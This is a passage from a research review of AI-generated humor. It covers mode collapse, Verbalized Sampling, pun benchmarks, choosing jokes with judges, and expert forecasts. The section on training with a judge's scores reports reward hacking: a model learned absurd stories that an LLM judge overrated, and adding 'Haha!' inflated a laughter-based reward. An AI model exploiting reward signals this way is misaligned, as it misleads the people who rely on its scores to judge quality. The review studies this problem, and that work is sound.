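This narrowing is usually called mode collapse, after the statistical term for the most common value. Zhang and colleagues tracked it in Tulu 3, a family of open models with a published version from each stage of training. They had each version continue poems, and scored how much the poems differed in meaning, from 0% to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on examples of good answers, and to 10.8% after training on preferences between answers.

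Zhang and colleagues blame the people whose preferences the developers collect. They argue that raters like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this affects their scores even when a less familiar answer is just as good. They write the score a text receives as

reward = true quality + α log *p*

where *p* is the probability that the base model gives the text, which serves as a measure of how typical it is. A positive α means that raters give typical text extra credit. Post-training looks for the behavior with the highest reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best solution gives each of several equally good jokes a probability proportional to

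*p*^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Suppose the base model tells one joke half the time and two others a quarter of the time each, and α equals β. Then γ is 2, so the probabilities are squared and rescaled. The common joke then makes up two thirds of the output and the others a sixth each, and the effective number of jokes falls from 2.7 to 2. This is like halving the sampling temperature, but for whole jokes instead of single words.

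Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of answers from a public collection of ratings that weren't about jokes. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct, but the more typical one tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure typicality. Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. A clearly written answer may be both more typical and more helpful, and this method would count its advantage as bias.

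The way people rate answers may be a simpler and equally important cause of repeated jokes. Raters compare one answer with another and never see the many answers a model gives to the same request. The scarecrow joke is a good answer for someone who hasn't heard it, and these ratings don't penalize a model for telling it to everyone.

Preference training can't fully explain the loss of variety, because Tulu lost more than half of its variety before its developers trained it on preferences. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers separating a user's message from the assistant's reply alone made models' writing less varied, and raising the temperature did not fix this.

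### Asking for five jokes at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, Verbalized Sampling, is to prompt the model for five randomly sampled responses, each with its probability. A variant requests only responses with a probability below 0.10. They argue that a collapsed model answers a request for one joke with its most likely joke, but its most likely answer to a request for five jokes is a list, which has to contain other jokes too. If the model must also state probabilities, its most likely list should resemble what the base model would have produced.

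The stated probabilities carry some information. When Claude Sonnet 4 named US states with a probability for each, those probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large sample of web text. When asked directly, it kept giving answers like California and Texas.

Thirty people then rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
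|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 |
| A list of responses | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 |

For jokes, the plain list achieved 1.10 of the 1.18 points gained, so the probabilities hardly mattered. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for questions with many right answers. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, it scored 92.8% for coverage when asked only for all the answers and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities. Someone who wants a more varied set of jokes can ask for several at once.

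More varied jokes aren't necessarily original, though. Verbalized Sampling produced five different car jokes in place of the flat tire, including old puns about a Jedi who drives a "Toy-Yoda" and a sheep who drives a "Lamb-orghini". Another reused "two-tired" from the bicycle joke that ChatGPT kept telling in 2023. The jokes about drinking included an old one about a man on a whiskey diet who has lost three days. The method seems to have drawn more jokes from the model's memory, without necessarily creating new ones.

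Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra variety comes with little or no loss of quality, but their detailed results are more mixed. Asking for a list, with or without probabilities, lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. In those models, versions of the method that let the model reason first or continue over several turns improved quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality of the jokes using a rubric from Narad and colleagues' test of joke explanations, and it is unclear how well such a rubric measures whether a joke is funny. The human raters scored only variety, so it is still unknown whether people find the more varied jokes as funny as the repeated ones.

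### New puns that nobody could have memorized

Phunny tests models on puns they are unlikely to have seen. A model that only repeats its training text should fail on new puns. Cocchieri and colleagues asked models to understand, finish and write puns. o3-mini did better than people at finishing puns, which is hard to explain by copying. However, the abstract describes the models as consistently worse than people.

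Scores fell steeply on the understanding task. It included the 350 real puns and 700 altered ones, in which the researchers had replaced the subject with a related or an unrelated word. For example, they changed "cat" to "pet" in "What do you call a cat that blocks vision? Cataract", which ruins the pun because "cataract" doesn't begin with "pet". A model had to accept and explain the real puns and reject the altered ones.

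| | Real puns understood | Altered puns rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People | 87.9% | 90.9% |
| o3-mini | 78.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 64.9% | 16.2% |
| Phi-3.5 (3B) | 14.9% | 47.7% |

The model o3-mini accepted "cartographer" as a pun about a van that draws maps because a cartographer makes maps. It overlooked that the pun depends on the word "car", which was missing from the question. It also rejected "carpenter", a real pun about a car that fixes things, because carpenters work with wood.

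Cocchieri and colleagues see this as a failure to generalize what a model has learned to new cases. The real puns were as new as the altered ones, and o3-mini understood most of them, so the result isn't evidence of memorization. The failure looks like one that Xu and colleagues found in newer models, which labeled most non-puns as puns until they had to name the two words and the two meanings.

The writing task is more relevant to originality. When models could choose any subject, Cocchieri and colleagues counted how many of the 50 riddles were valid and how often the subjects and answers differed.

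| | Valid riddles | Distinct subjects | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.8% | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 38% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 60% | 88% |
| Phi-3.5 (3B) | 95.4% | 2.3% | 7% |

Phi-3.5, the weakest model at understanding and finishing real puns, scored well on validity by writing almost the same riddle over and over. o3-mini also repeated itself, but it could write about many more subjects than it chose by itself. When the researchers gave it 104 subjects, it wrote valid riddles for nearly all of them. A test that lets the model pick its own subject therefore measures its habits along with its ability.

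### "Seemingly novel" puns

In 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's behavior and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to the card, the company's Opus models mostly reuse puns already online, while Mythos Preview comes up with "decent and seemingly novel ones". One of the card's three examples is "The cartographer's marriage fell apart. Too much projection." Another is about a philosopher who avoids commitment by "Kierke-guarding his options".

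The remark is one of the card's anecdotes, and Anthropic doesn't describe any check for novelty or state how many puns its staff read before choosing three. Each of the three puts a member of some profession in an everyday situation and describes the situation with a term from that profession. Many existing jokes have this form, so even if the puns are new, they may follow an old template.

The simplest check for originality is to search the web for the joke's exact wording, but this finds only verbatim copies. Finding reworded versions requires a search by meaning. For the cartographer joke, that means looking for any joke that uses "projection" to mean both a way of flattening the globe onto a map and the habit of seeing one's own feelings in other people. The search also has to exclude pages newer than the model's training data, because Anthropic has since published the pun online. Anthropic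 could also search the training data. If no version of the pun turned up there, the model can't have copied it, although somebody else might have thought of it first.

Three examples are too few to compare models. A better test would take a few hundred random puns from Mythos Preview, from an Opus model and from people, discard those that don't work, and count how many of the rest have an earlier version. The human figure matters because people also reinvent old puns. If a tenth of the human puns already existed, the same rate in a model would not be evidence of copying.

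Testers can also make copying difficult from the start, as the MWAHAHA contest did by requiring each joke to use a rare pair of words or be about a given headline. Even then, models can write similar jokes. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* shows what three models wrote about a headline on the EU's botched attempt to regulate AI. GPT-5 joked about a website that makes visitors prove they aren't robots, and Gemini 3 Pro about killbots that have to accept cookies before they can fire. Neither joke is likely to be a copy, but both are about the same sort of pop-up.

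### Can a predictor of likely words surprise anyone?

Some researchers think the problem goes deeper than post-training. Like Loakman and colleagues, they argue that training favors likely words, while a punchline has to be unexpected. *HumorGen* claims that predicting the next token "inherently conflicts" with the surprise that comedy needs. *Getting Serious about Humor* (2024) suggests that this kind of training doesn't give models the creativity to write jokes. It found that models of the time wrote humor poorly but removed it from texts better than crowd workers did, and proposed that they were good at replacing a twist with something reasonable and probable.

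The argument depends on a word being equally likely for the model and for the audience, which need not be true. For example, the sentence "The tailor won his court case because he had an excellent ___" can end in the pun "suit". Suppose "suit" has a probability of 1% in ordinary text and 60% in a joke. Its surprisal is then 6.6 bits for a listener who expects an ordinary remark but 0.7 bits for a model that is telling a joke, which makes it the safe choice for the model.

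A model that is unsure what kind of text it is writing falls in between:

*p*(suit) = *P*(joke) × *p*(suit | joke) + *P*(not a joke) × *p*(suit | not a joke)

If the model gives the text a 5% chance of being a joke, the probability of "suit" is 0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 4%. These numbers are invented, but the student project on puns described earlier found the same pattern in the largest Llama, which finished sentences with a pun much more often after two other puns than after two literal sentences.

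The argument is also flawed because a model can choose a fairly likely word at every step and still write a sentence that nobody has written before. If a model writes 20 words, each with a probability of 50%, the probability of the whole text is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million.

Training also does not penalize surprise as such. The training text includes many jokes, and a model predicts them better if it assigns high probability to the endings that joke writers choose. To give "suit" a 60% probability in a joke it has never seen, the model has to connect the word to both a tailor and a court case, which is most of what understanding the pun requires. The result on removing humor is also consistent with this argument, because an editor has to find the twist before replacing it.

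A language model's most likely response to "Tell me a joke" tends to be a joke that many people have already told, and post-training makes it even more likely. One example is the joke about the scarecrow who won an award because he was outstanding in his field. It can surprise a child who has never heard it, so it has the incongruity that a theory of humor would require, but it won't surprise someone who heard it from the same chatbot last week.

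## Choosing the best joke and training for humor

A user can get past the scarecrow joke by asking a model for fifty jokes, but someone then has to find the good one. Writing jokes this way requires both producing candidates and choosing among them. A model that can't produce good candidates needs better or more varied drafts, but one that can't choose well may already be writing good jokes and failing to select them.

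### What fifty attempts are worth

A perfect judge would always pick the funniest of 50 random jokes from a model. If the funniness of the model's jokes follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that joke will be, on average, about 2.25 standard deviations above the model's typical joke, which makes it funnier than nearly 99% of what the model writes.

Real judges follow human taste only in part. If *r* is the correlation between a judge's scores and human taste, and *eₙ* is the expected height of the best of *n* jokes above the average, then the joke that the judge picks will on average gain

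gain = *r* × *eₙ*

With *r* = 0.3 and 50 jokes, the gain is 0.3 × 2.25, or about 0.67 standard deviations. Such a joke is better than only about three quarters of the model's output.

| Number of jokes | Perfect judge | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 0.97 |

On average, the judge with a correlation of 0.6 picks a slightly better joke from 5 than the judge with 0.3 picks from 50. Raising the weaker judge's correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as letting it choose from about 450 jokes instead of 50.

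Researchers more often report a judge's accuracy at picking the funnier of two jokes. If the judge's scores and the jokes' funniness are both normally distributed, that accuracy is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation between them. A correlation of 0.3 therefore gives an accuracy of about 60%, and 0.6 gives about 70%.

The gain from picking the best joke is proportional to the standard deviation of the writer's joke quality, so variety matters too. If all 50 candidates are the scarecrow joke, even a perfect judge gains nothing. A writer whose jokes are worse on average but twice as varied in quality can produce the better joke after selection.

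### "Humor Is an Audience"

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that modern models write plenty of plausible jokes, and that the hard part is often knowing which one a given audience will like. In their entry in the MWAHAHA contest, subtitled "Humor Is an Audience", they put most of their effort into choosing among jokes.

The system first has Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 list associations with the headline or the required words, expand and refine the list, and combine the associations into jokes. It also asks them for unlikely answers, as in Verbalized Sampling. This gives 50 candidate jokes per prompt. Simple checks remove any that break the length limit or omit a required word, and the system keeps one joke from each group of near-duplicates.

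To choose among the rest, Tikhonov and Ivanov needed to describe what makes one joke beat another. For each pair of jokes that people had compared, they had a language model write seven to ten short notes on how the two differed. They grouped several thousand notes by meaning, dropped the small groups and merged the overlapping ones. That left 17 features, including "Clear Punchline", "Economy of Words", "Self-Deprecation" and "Dark Humor".

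A language model then scores each new pair on every feature, from 0 if the second joke fits it better to 1 if the first does. In one example, the first joke is about someone who knows all the digits of pi but forgets the order, and the second is about a friend whose fear of pi is irrational. The pair scores 1.0 on natural dialogue, but the second joke fits wordplay and brevity better. A regression fitted to human choices predicts the winner from these scores, and a Bradley-Terry model uses the predictions to rank the candidates.

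They trained the preference model on Reddit votes, judgments from paid raters at the company Scale AI, and data from their own website, Humor Arena, which had collected 2,543 comparisons from visitors. The table shows how often the model's predictions matched human choices.

| Comparisons to predict | Trained on the same source | Trained on Humor Arena | Language model asked "which joke is better?" |
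|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 61% | 41% |
| Scale AI | 64% | 61% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 77% | 37% |

The middle column is the most relevant to the contest. Tikhonov and Ivanov used the model trained on Humor Arena because the organizers' process did not let them learn the contest audience's taste from the trial round, as they had hoped. If the model was also right 61% of the time with the contest's voters, its correlation with their taste was about 0.34, and choosing among 50 candidates gained about 0.76 standard deviations. The true gain may be lower, because jokes on one prompt from the same few models are probably closer in quality than the pairs in these tests.

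The 32% accuracy in the last column is strange. Random guessing would be right half the time, so this judge must be systematically wrong, and reversing its answers would give 68%, more than the preference model scored on the Scale AI pairs. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain this, though they may have counted ties or unusable answers as errors. Until someone checks, the column is poor evidence that the 17 features are what helped.

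The system tied for first place with eight others in English, where it was rated 1041, and with seven others in Chinese, where it was rated 1081. The leaderboards in *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* show that the organizers' simple baseline had the highest rating in the tied English group, at 1081. Its 40-point lead is within the margin of error, but the result gives no sign that selection helped.

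The RAGthoven entry produced similar results. It had a model plan a joke, write 12 versions, criticize them and pick one. The entry was rated below the baseline in English and above it in Spanish, but neither difference was significant. Its developers thought going from 4 candidates to 12 had clearly improved the jokes, but that was their own impression.

The contest can't show whether selection is the bottleneck, because the entries differed in their models and prompts as well as in how they chose jokes. Tikhonov and Ivanov did not have people compare the chosen jokes with random ones from the same 50. Such a comparison could include a third set, picked from those 50 by people. If the people's picks were much funnier than the preference model's, selection would be the bottleneck, but if they were hardly better than the random jokes, the bottleneck would be the quality of the candidates.

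BAHAHA, another entry, came closest to that third set. *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026) describes a system that writes up to 50 candidates in 15 styles inspired by comedians. A smaller model ranks them, and people use the ranking to help choose a joke. The system placed second in Chinese, behind the fully automatic system of Tikhonov and Ivanov. Involving people therefore brought no visible advantage, although the two systems also started from different candidates. The ranking people used was itself based on the joke-writing model's ratings of its own jokes, because the smaller model had been trained on them.

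### Better candidates from a theory of humor

In 2024 the candidates looked like the obvious weakness, since Horvitz and colleagues had found in *Getting Serious about Humor* that models were better at removing humor from a text than at adding it. A newer system called HOMER tries to improve the writing with the General Theory of Verbal Humor. Shang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Wings of Imagination*, split the work of captioning a *New Yorker* cartoon into three roles, all played by a language model:

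1. An extractor describes the scene and lists its script oppositions. For the cartoon with the enormous coffee mugs, one is normal cups against gigantic cups.
2. An "imaginator" picks things in the scene to joke about and builds chains of associations from each, such as coffee cups, milk, cream, cow. It adds words from a database of existing jokes.
3. A generator picks an opposition and a chain at random and writes the caption. Here it wrote "HR says we can expense a cow now."

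The second role has to decide which words from the joke database to keep. Part of the score for each word is

*T* + *T e*^(−*T*) × *C*

where *T* is how similar the word is to the one in the chain, from 0 to 1, and *C* is how little their neighboring concepts in a dictionary overlap. A word with *T* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.9 scores about 0.77, while a wholly unrelated one with *T* = 0.1 and *C* = 1 scores 0.19. The formula therefore favors words that are related but not too close, which is a rough version of what script opposition asks for.

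Shang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the captions with some of the ten captions readers had rated highest for each cartoon. The table shows how much each part of the system contributed when GPT-4o played the roles.

| What the generator received | Captions that beat a top-ten human caption |
|---|---|
| Cartoon only | 20.2% |
| Cartoon and association chains | 20.0% |
| Cartoon and description | 50.6% |
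| Cartoon, description and oppositions | 57.4% |
| Everything | 66.4% |

Most of the gain came from describing the picture. The parts taken from the theory, the oppositions and the chains, added 7 and 9 points. The model used for the roles matters more than either. With small models of 7 billion parameters, the complete system won 24% of the time in one case and 10% in the other, so a theory of humor can't make up for a weak model.

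The 66.4% is probably too high, since human judges had preferred top human captions to those of GPT-4 and Claude. GPT-5 picked the crowd's favorite in 73.5% of pairs of human-written captions, but that doesn't test how it judges machine-written ones. In the Oogiri study, Sakabe and colleagues found that models, unlike people, rated other models' answers about as highly as the best human answers. Twenty people rated HOMER's captions above those of six other methods, with a score of 3.54 out of 5 on one set of cartoons against 3.16 for the next best method. They rated no human captions, so their scores don't show whether HOMER beats people.

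Shang and colleagues also report that at least one of five captions wins 89.2% of the time. Reaching that rate with a single caption would require always picking a winner from the five whenever there is one.

### Training a model on a judge's scores

Selecting the best joke doesn't change the model that writes the jokes, but reinforcement learning does, by making jokes that the judge scores highly more likely. Vural and colleagues trained models to choose captions in much the same way, but each of their questions had a right answer. Joke writing has only the judge's score, so training will favor whatever scores well, including jokes the judge overrates.

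A 2025 LessWrong post, *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, shows this happening. Its author trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When the judge scored only funniness, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. When the instructions also rewarded originality, it switched to absurd stories with a "bonus joke" at the end. GPT-4.1's scores rose steadily, but the author did not find the highest-scoring jokes funny. One commenter trained Qwen to write the least funny joke possible and preferred the result, in which a dog says "I'm not a dog person".

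In *Comedic Fool's Gold*, Sam Larson looked for such weaknesses before training. One of his rewards was the probability that another model, continuing the conversation, would start its reply with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a message typically multiplied that probability by several hundred. A second reward was based on incongruity-resolution and required a reply to be far from the ordinary continuation but close to a predicted twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies whose words Larson had shuffled into nonsense.

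Larson dropped the second reward and deleted laughter from the text before scoring it with the first. He then trained a larger Qwen model with a reward that also covered staying on topic and avoiding repetition. The overall score rose from 0.65 to 0.74, but the humor part rose by only 0.009, short of the 0.015 target he had set in advance. Two repeats also missed the target, one of them barely.

For a master's thesis, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Lange (2026) trained a Qwen3 model on good human captions, then applied reinforcement learning with two rewards, one from a preference model trained on human ratings and one for text that is surprising but relevant. In 920 rankings, people strongly preferred the human captions and did not rate the final model above the one trained only to imitate good captions. Lange attributes this to both rewards responding to incongruity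 whether or not anything resolves it. For a cartoon with hunters, voters liked "Pachydermatologists", which requires seeing the hunters as parasites on an animal's skin, but the preference model chose "I prefer it to the spray", a more generic line about skin trouble. The preference model also gave 70.5% of the captions in one test a higher score after Lange deleted the @ characters from them.

*From Perception to Punchline* (2025) presents similar training as effective for a meme generator, using a reward learned from pairs of captions. It includes a proof that expected humor can change only by a limited amount while the model stays close to its starting point. Staying close limits both the harm from a noisy judge and the possible improvement.

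Larson cites the caption study by Jifan Zhang, Lalit Jain and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning from human preferences won less often than generating many captions and choosing the best. This may be because training is far more likely to reach jokes that the judge gets badly wrong. When choosing from 50 jokes, the judge scores only 50 ordinary attempts, most of which resemble the jokes it learned from. Training runs through many thousands of attempts and moves the model toward whatever scored well.

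### HumorGen's six personas

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra avoided that search by choosing the best jokes in advance and training a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate them. They gave two larger models, Kimi-K2 and Qwen 2.5 32B, six personas based on theories of humor. For example, the Neurotic comes from the theory that laughter releases tension, the Optimist from benign violation theory, and the Wordsmith from theories of ambiguity. The models used these personas to write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts. Llama 3.3 70B then compared the jokes in pairs, and the ten best for each prompt became training examples.

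On 400 new prompts, most of them unlike the news headlines in the training data, the small model's rating was 1128, up from 643 before training. It beat Gemini 2.5 Pro (1059) but not GPT-5 (1336). Two further rounds of training on the same rankings, one on pairs of better and worse jokes and one weighted by each joke's score, did not improve the model. Ajayi and Mitra conclude that good data matters more than the training method. The later rounds may also have added little because the same judge's choices had already shaped the first.

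Llama also judged the final test. A second judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave similar ratings, but people agreed with Llama less. Three students compared 60 pairs of jokes, and Llama matched the majority on 35 of them (58.3%). Random guessing would do at least this well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra call the result well above chance.

They then trained the small model further on 998 jokes by the stand-up comedian Shaun Eli, and its rating fell from 1083.9 to 653.1. With that gap, the original model would beat the retrained one in about 92% of comparisons. They attribute the drop to stand-up's dependence on live delivery, which means it teaches a model little about writing a punchline that works on the page.

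The new model mostly wrote riddles, such as one about a nonalcoholic spirit that joins the gym to build strength. Ajayi and Mitra call the "Why did..." form typical of stand-up, but it is at least as typical of children's joke books. On the 400 prompts, the comedian-trained model rated 666, close to the 643 of the model before any humor training, so the extra jokes may simply have erased what it had learned. Only language models judged the result, and the original model had trained on jokes that one of those judges preferred, so any change of style was likely to lower the rating. The experiment shows that human jokes can be poor training data, but not that Eli's jokes are worse than the personas'.

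### More creative, or a borrowed taste?

Generating 50 jokes and keeping one doesn't change the model that writes them, which could already produce the chosen joke. Picking one of 50 adds at most log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits of information, usually far fewer than writing the joke takes. But the choice may determine whether the final joke is any good, and it depends on the judge's taste. In RAGthoven, the same model wrote the jokes and chose among them, so the taste was also the writer's.

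A model trained on jokes that a judge selected learns the judge's preferences. In HumorGen, each persona wrote a sixth of the candidates, but Llama, the judge, ranked the Neurotic's jokes highest and the Wordsmith's lowest. The Neurotic supplied 24% of the training examples and the Wordsmith 9%, so the small model learned to favor anxious rambling over wordplay. For a headline about Denzel Washington no longer watching movies, Llama's top-ranked joke had him staring at his Oscar until "the statue begs for a projector". Many readers would prefer the one-liner that Llama ranked 23rd of 24, in which even Washington is tired of seeing himself on a screen.

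A writer can borrow taste and still be creative. Comedians also keep the jokes that get laughs and drop the rest. But they learn from the people they want to amuse, while most of the models here learned from another model's predictions of what those people would find funny. Even a model trained on people's real choices may learn little more than what is generally popular. Fettach and colleagues trained a program on players' choices in *Cards Against Humanity*, and it picked the winning card 19.8% of the time, against 19.1% for always choosing the most popular card.

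Some researchers remove taste from the reward. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* trains models on the board game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that must lead teammates to some words on the board and not to others. "Platform", for example, could link a chair, an altar and a stage. The reward depends on which words another model guesses from the clue, so nobody has to judge whether the clue is clever. The model with 8 billion parameters improved modestly on 8 of 10 creativity tests, while the two smaller models became less creative and better at reasoning. This trains models to find remote connections, which a pun needs, but doesn't teach them which connections people find funny.

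To test whether training for humor has made a model more creative, a researcher could sample a few thousand jokes from the model before training and 50 from the model after it. People who had no part in training the judge would then pick the best jokes from each set. If the best jokes from before training are as good as the best from after, training has only made the model more likely to produce jokes it could already write.

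## Expert claims about what models cannot do

Few people who call language models unfunny have run an experiment of that kind. Most have asked a chatbot for a few jokes and drawn a general conclusion in an interview or a blog post. Some of them know a great deal about AI or comedy, so it would be useful to know how often their conclusions are right, but hardly any of those conclusions are precise enough to check.

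### What "can't" leaves open

"AI can't write jokes" might mean that ChatGPT once told the speaker a joke that fell flat. It might also mean that no program will ever write a joke worth performing. Anyone can confirm the weak version in a minute, and no experiment can confirm the strong one, since a better program may always come along. To make a claim that evidence could settle, the speaker has to specify four things:

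- The model. "AI" can mean a free chatbot from 2023 or the strongest system of late 2026, and a base model or an assistant.
- The elicitation, meaning the prompts, samples and tools used to get a model's best performance. The same model can look very different after one plain request and after writing fifty drafts for a good judge to choose from.
- The standard. Beating crowd workers is much easier than beating the top captions in *The New Yorker*'s contest.
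- The time. A failure today supports "not yet". "Never" needs an argument about something that all future models will lack.

In September 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote, in a passage that Willison (2025) reposted, that "right now" AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper, at least if the paper had to be correct and good. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its models. Aaronson's claim was only about AI at the time, so these results don't refute it, but anyone who remembered it as a permanent limit would have been wrong.

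### Verdicts on machine humor since 2023

In *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares* (2023), the humorist Simon Rich agreed with his colleagues that ChatGPT was bad at jokes, but he thought OpenAI had made it that way by training it to be predictable and unthreatening. A friend at the company had shown him code-davinci-002, an older model without that training. It wrote parody headlines such as "Experts Warn that War in Ukraine Could Become Even More Boring", and Rich wasn't sure he could beat them. He worried that machines would soon take his job, and predicted that in about five years AI would beat any writer in a blind test.

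Rich printed five headlines without reporting how many he had read, so they show what the model could do at its best. He was also promoting a book that the model had written and he had helped edit. But others shared his view. According to Jordan News' *In the battle between bots and comedians, AI is killing* (2023), computer scientists who had once been cautious now expected robots to produce professional comedy regularly within years. Nikcevic (2024) replied to Rich the following spring in *As an aspiring screenwriter, AI comedy is good but not good enough*. Whether AI comedy is good enough depends on its use, since a headline can briefly amuse a reader without helping a writer who has to fill an episode.

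A 2024 *New York Times* profile, reposted by Artdaily as *If Artificial Intelligence is coming for comedy writers, Simon Rich is ready*, gives Rich's forecast as four years, which still means 2028. Rich also said he would keep writing even if a machine could match him, because he writes to connect with people. His forecast could come true without making him redundant, because a blind test hides who wrote the story and some readers care about that.

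In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy complained that language models know about three jokes. He said any single answer looks fine, but ten answers to the same request are the same. He suspected there might be no fundamental solution, and thought that people's thinking also narrows as they age. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that models do this but was more optimistic about a fix. He thought the problem looked like a "skill issue" and wanted to try fixing it.

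Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, thinks current models are "truly awful at humor". In *How Humor Works*, he argues that laughter signals membership of a group, and that a joke is funny because it separates insiders who get it from outsiders who don't. He says people rarely explain jokes in writing, since an explanation lets everybody in. He thinks models therefore treat humor as mostly incongruity, as someone would if they had read many jokes without getting any of them.

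Cohen names no model and describes no test. He also claims that models don't understand humor at all, which is wrong about the leading models of early 2025. They did well at explaining jokes in Narad and colleagues' test. His theory could still be right about writing jokes. He addressed the post partly to language models, so a researcher could test the theory by putting the post in a prompt and having people compare the jokes written with and without it.

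The comedian Garrett Millerick commissioned an AI built from 15 years of his stand-up to perform in his Edinburgh show in the summer of 2026. In *Could AI replace me?*, Millerick (2026) called it "terrifyingly good" and described comics, agents and producers reacting with wonder and then panic. Three years earlier, the comedians in Mirowski and colleagues' workshops had found chatbots bland. Both verdicts could be right, because those comedians used general chatbots, while Millerick's program took its developers four months to build and could draw on his whole act. But Millerick had a show to sell, and he reported no reactions from a paying audience.

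Staff at Anthropic made the most confident claim. Landymore (2026), in *Eggheads at Anthropic Said They Used Claude to "Solve" Humor*, repeats a story that Jacob Coxon, a former employee, told *New York Magazine* in October 2026. When Coxon joined, colleagues who had trained a version of Claude for humor announced that they had solved humor. He replied that they clearly hadn't. The story relies on one man's memory of a chat channel, and his colleagues may have been joking.

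| When | Claim | What it leaves open | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Rich: AI will beat any writer in a blind test in about five years | The readers, the task, the number of attempts | Due in 2028 |
| October 2025 | Karpathy: models know about three jokes | Which model, which request | Nobody seems to have counted a newer model's jokes |
| By May 2026 | *Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?*: the leading models aren't funny | The models' names, any judge but the writer | The essay's claim about science fell within days |
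| Undated | Cohen: models are awful at humor | Model, request, standard and time | Models from 2025 explain most jokes well |
| August 2026 | Millerick: an AI version of him is terrifyingly good | Audience ratings, any comparison | No published test |
| October 2026 | Coxon: colleagues had not solved humor, as they claimed | What "solved" means | No published test |

Only Rich gave a date, and only Karpathy gave a number. None of the six specified whose laughter would count. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy came closer to a standard when he wrote, in IAI's *The first great joke told by AI might be the last one*, that no system had matched a top human comedian. Almost every person also fails that standard. One of his examples is the chatbot Meena, which told a user that horses go to "Hayvard".

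### Old patterns and new insights

*Why Can't AI Tell Jokes?* takes from the philosopher Toby Ord a reason to expect models to be bad at jokes. The same reason applies to science, where it is easier to check. Suppose someone has measured the temperature at every kilometer along a straight road. Estimating it between two measurements is interpolation, and estimating it beyond the last one is extrapolation. Ord uses "hyperpolation" for estimating it in a field beside the road, a direction in which nobody has measured anything.

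The essayist argues that training fits a model closely to existing text, so the model becomes excellent at applying old patterns to new cases but seldom finds the new direction that a brand new joke or scientific result needs. As evidence, the essayist cites a set of bad jokes and the number of wholly AI-driven scientific discoveries, which the essayist put at "precisely zero". The essayist considers this limitation a serious technical problem but not a permanent barrier.

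The essay was online by May 18, 2026. Two days later OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four pairs, and squashing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. For large numbers of points, mathematicians believed that nothing could do much better than a square grid. Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs grows no faster than

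*n*^(1+o(1))

where o(1) stands for a quantity that shrinks to 0 as *n* grows. Readers of a forum thread, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, quoted what the model proved instead. For infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least

*n*^(1+δ)

pairs, where δ is a fixed number above 0. The advantage over *n* therefore keeps growing as a power of *n*, which Erdős had thought impossible.

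According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that excited him in itself. *The Month AI Conquered Math* includes the reaction that AI can have original and ingenious ideas.

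If mathematics counts as science, the claim of "precisely zero" was out of date in two days. The example is weaker evidence against the broader argument, because the essayist had already granted that models produce useful mathematics by applying existing tricks in new places, and borrowing tools from a distant field could be a spectacular case of that.

The Unique Games Conjecture is harder to fit into the argument. It concerns problems such as splitting a group of people in two so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are separated. Perfect answers are impractical to find for large groups, so programs approximate. The conjecture implies that for many such problems, getting even slightly closer than the standard method is NP-hard, which means nobody expects a fast way to do it. OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture on October 6, 2026, with a version for the proof checker Lean.

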